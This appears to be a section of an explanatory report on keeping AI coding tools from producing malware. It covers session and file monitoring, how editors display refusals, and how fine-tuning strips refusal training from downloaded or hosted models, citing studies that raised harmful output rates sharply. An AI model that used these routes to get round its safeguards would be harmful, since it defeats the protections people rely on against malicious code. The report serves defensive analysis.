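### Inspecting files and whole sessions

Harm can build up over many small changes, none of which looks serious. Kumar and Maple recommend that coding agents inspect the files they write and monitor the whole session, rather than judge each message separately. A filter that reads only the chat can miss what an agent writes into a file.

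Agents work for minutes at a time, so a thorough check before the software saves or runs a file would add relatively little delay. The check could cover several related files together, which would help when the code's purpose is clear only from the whole project.

A similar check could run in the background for inline suggestions. The editor might scan the file every few minutes and pause suggestions if the file looked malicious. This would avoid the time limit on individual suggestions and could catch a program that a user had built a few lines at a time. But the user would keep any code they had accepted before the scan.

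Reviewing sessions afterwards also requires a company to keep more of its customers' code. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5.2 and excludes customers whose older agreements rule out storage, unless it grants an exception. A business with confidential source code may choose a different product. A code editor could avoid the need for storage by scanning files on the developer's computer, but a malicious user might turn the scanner off.

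Kumar and Maple have not tested their proposals. They also note that nobody has worked out how to catch harmful sessions without obstructing legitimate security research, which may routinely involve files full of malicious examples.

### What a refusal should look like at the cursor

An empty suggestion is the simplest refusal, and it keeps unwanted text out of the file. But it looks the same as when the model has no suggestion, so someone whose legitimate work is blocked would not know there was a decision to appeal.

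A model could refuse by suggesting a comment in the code. Developers would see it, but they might accept it by accident and leave it in the file. The comment would then become part of the context for the next suggestion, so the model might keep refusing after the developer had removed the suspicious code, or it might treat the comment as ordinary text and continue past it.

A notice outside the code avoids both problems. Anthropic's API already returns refusals in a form that editors could use. The example response in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* has no content, but it includes a stop reason of "refusal", a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation to show the user. An editor could leave the file unchanged and display the explanation in its status bar, with a link for reporting mistakes. It should show the notice once per file rather than at every keystroke, because one suspicious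 file could trigger hundreds of refusals.

A notice gives attackers some feedback about what triggers the filter, but naming only a broad category reveals less than a detailed explanation would. Even without a notice, attackers can often guess the triggers from repeated empty suggestions. The benefit to developers and researchers seems to outweigh that risk.

Code editors also need to handle refusals that arrive late. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that can stop an answer after the model has begun to write it. A partial suggestion could already contain the most important line of the malicious code, so the editor should wait for the check to finish before it displays anything.

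Switching to a weaker model, as Anthropic does when it blocks some requests to Fable, would be less useful for completion. Switching keeps the most capable model away from risky work, but a weaker model may still be able to write four missing lines. A small completion model may also lack the safeguards that Anthropic's fallback models have.

### What remains after people download a model

A downloaded model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training sets. Refusal training and the choice of training data affect those numbers, so the download includes their effects. Filters, account checks and session monitoring are separate software. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but users don't have to run it.

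Users can also undo refusal training by fine-tuning the model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 pairs of harmful requests and answers, and its rate of harmful output rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps. The version they trained to refuse partway through an answer resisted this better in some cases, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still weakened it.

Limiting how far fine-tuning can change the model's first few tokens was more successful. With this limit, training on the same kind of harmful examples led to harmful outputs 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without it. A company that offers fine-tuning could impose the limit, but someone who trains a model on their own computer can leave it out.

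Hosted models can have the same weakness if customers can fine-tune them. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues needed long harmful answers for their experiments, so they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to create a misaligned GPT model. It complied with every harmful request from the four test sets they used.

Removing malware from the training data may be somewhat harder to undo than refusal training, because a user has to teach the model something new instead of just suppressing its refusals. But malware is publicly available to train on, and a model that already programs well may not need many examples.
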